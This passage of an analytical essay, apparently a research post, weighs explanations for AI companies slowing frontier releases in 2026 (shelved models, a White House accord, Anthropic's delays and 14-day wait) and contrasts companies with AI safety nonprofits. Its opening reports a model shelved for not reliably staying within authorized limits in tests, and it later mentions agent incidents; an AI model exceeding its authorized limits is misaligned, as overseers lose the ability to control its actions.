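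OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because it did not reliably stay within its authorized limits in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). OpenAI and Meta thus seem to have held back particular models because of problems they knew about, which they could have done without copying other companies. The figure for Google comes from Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an article hostile to Amodei's plan. If the figure is right, Google's support did not stop it from releasing new models. Google may have had no similar problems with its models, or its leaders may have found it easier to endorse pacing than to practise it.

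Governments also kept pushing companies in the same direction, though not towards a slowdown. President Trump rejected a slowdown, then on 29 September signed a voluntary accord with six companies, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies agreed to internal controls and outside auditors. It is hard to tell from this joint agreement what any of them would have done without the White House, or whether they copied one another.

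On 30 November, Amodei (2026) described in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* the steps Anthropic had taken on its own. It had delayed the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January, and had moved more than 100 employees from capabilities work to alignment and security. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* quotes him as saying that no security incident had prompted the pretraining delay. According to Freedom Bunker, Anthropic was also holding back general releases of new frontier models until it got better at detecting misuse.

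Payoff complementarity alone would not predict that Anthropic would slow down while Google kept releasing models. But how much a company loses by slowing down alone depends on how long the delay lasts. A company that is three months ahead would lose about half its lead in a six-week delay and would be three months behind after a six-month delay.

Anthropic now waits 14 days before letting a new frontier model help with research on its successors, except for safety work. Amodei wants Congress to make every company wait 60 to 90 days. The difference between these periods is only a rough measure of how much more Anthropic would do if its rivals had to do the same, because a company may ask for more than it expects to get. Critics also suspect Anthropic of wanting rules that favour established companies. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, argues that rules aimed at firms with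 large legal teams let those firms write the rules and keep others out.

Reputational herding would make a company reluctant to slow down alone, so Anthropic's decision to go first also counts against that explanation. The main disadvantage of slowing down alone is falling behind rivals, and some recruits and customers may think better of a company for accepting it.

There is about a 60% chance that a common shock, meaning the incidents plus faster AI progress, was the main cause of the turn to pacing. Payoff complementarity has perhaps a 20% chance of being the main cause, and reputational herding at most 10%. Internal records from OpenAI could change these estimates, especially if they showed that staff had considered and rejected embedded evaluators before 12 September.

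### Why nonprofits are different

These events are weak evidence about AI safety nonprofits, which have less to lose by moving alone. A company that delays a model may lose customers to a rival, but a nonprofit usually has no comparable loss when it leaves a popular research programme and other groups stay. It may even find more useful work, as the Centre for Effective Altruism could when 80,000 Hours stopped giving general career advice. A nonprofit therefore has less reason to base its plans on what others do, except where it needs shared tools or partners.

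Investors, customers, governments and recruits judge AI companies, often by different standards, while a nonprofit may depend on what one or two grantmakers think of its ability. Reputational herding could therefore be common among nonprofits even if it explains little of what the companies did.

Companies also make commitments partly to negotiate. When Anthropic says it would do more if its rivals did, it is describing its plans and trying to influence those rivals and their regulators. Nonprofits have less reason to do this, so their stated reasons may be a better guide to what they believe, at least when they aren't writing for a funder.

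The 2026 incidents could act as a common shock for companies but start an informational cascade among nonprofits. OpenAI can study its own records of what its agents did, while most nonprofits see only what the company and its chosen investigators publish. With less evidence of their own, nonprofits have more reason to rely on each other's reactions.
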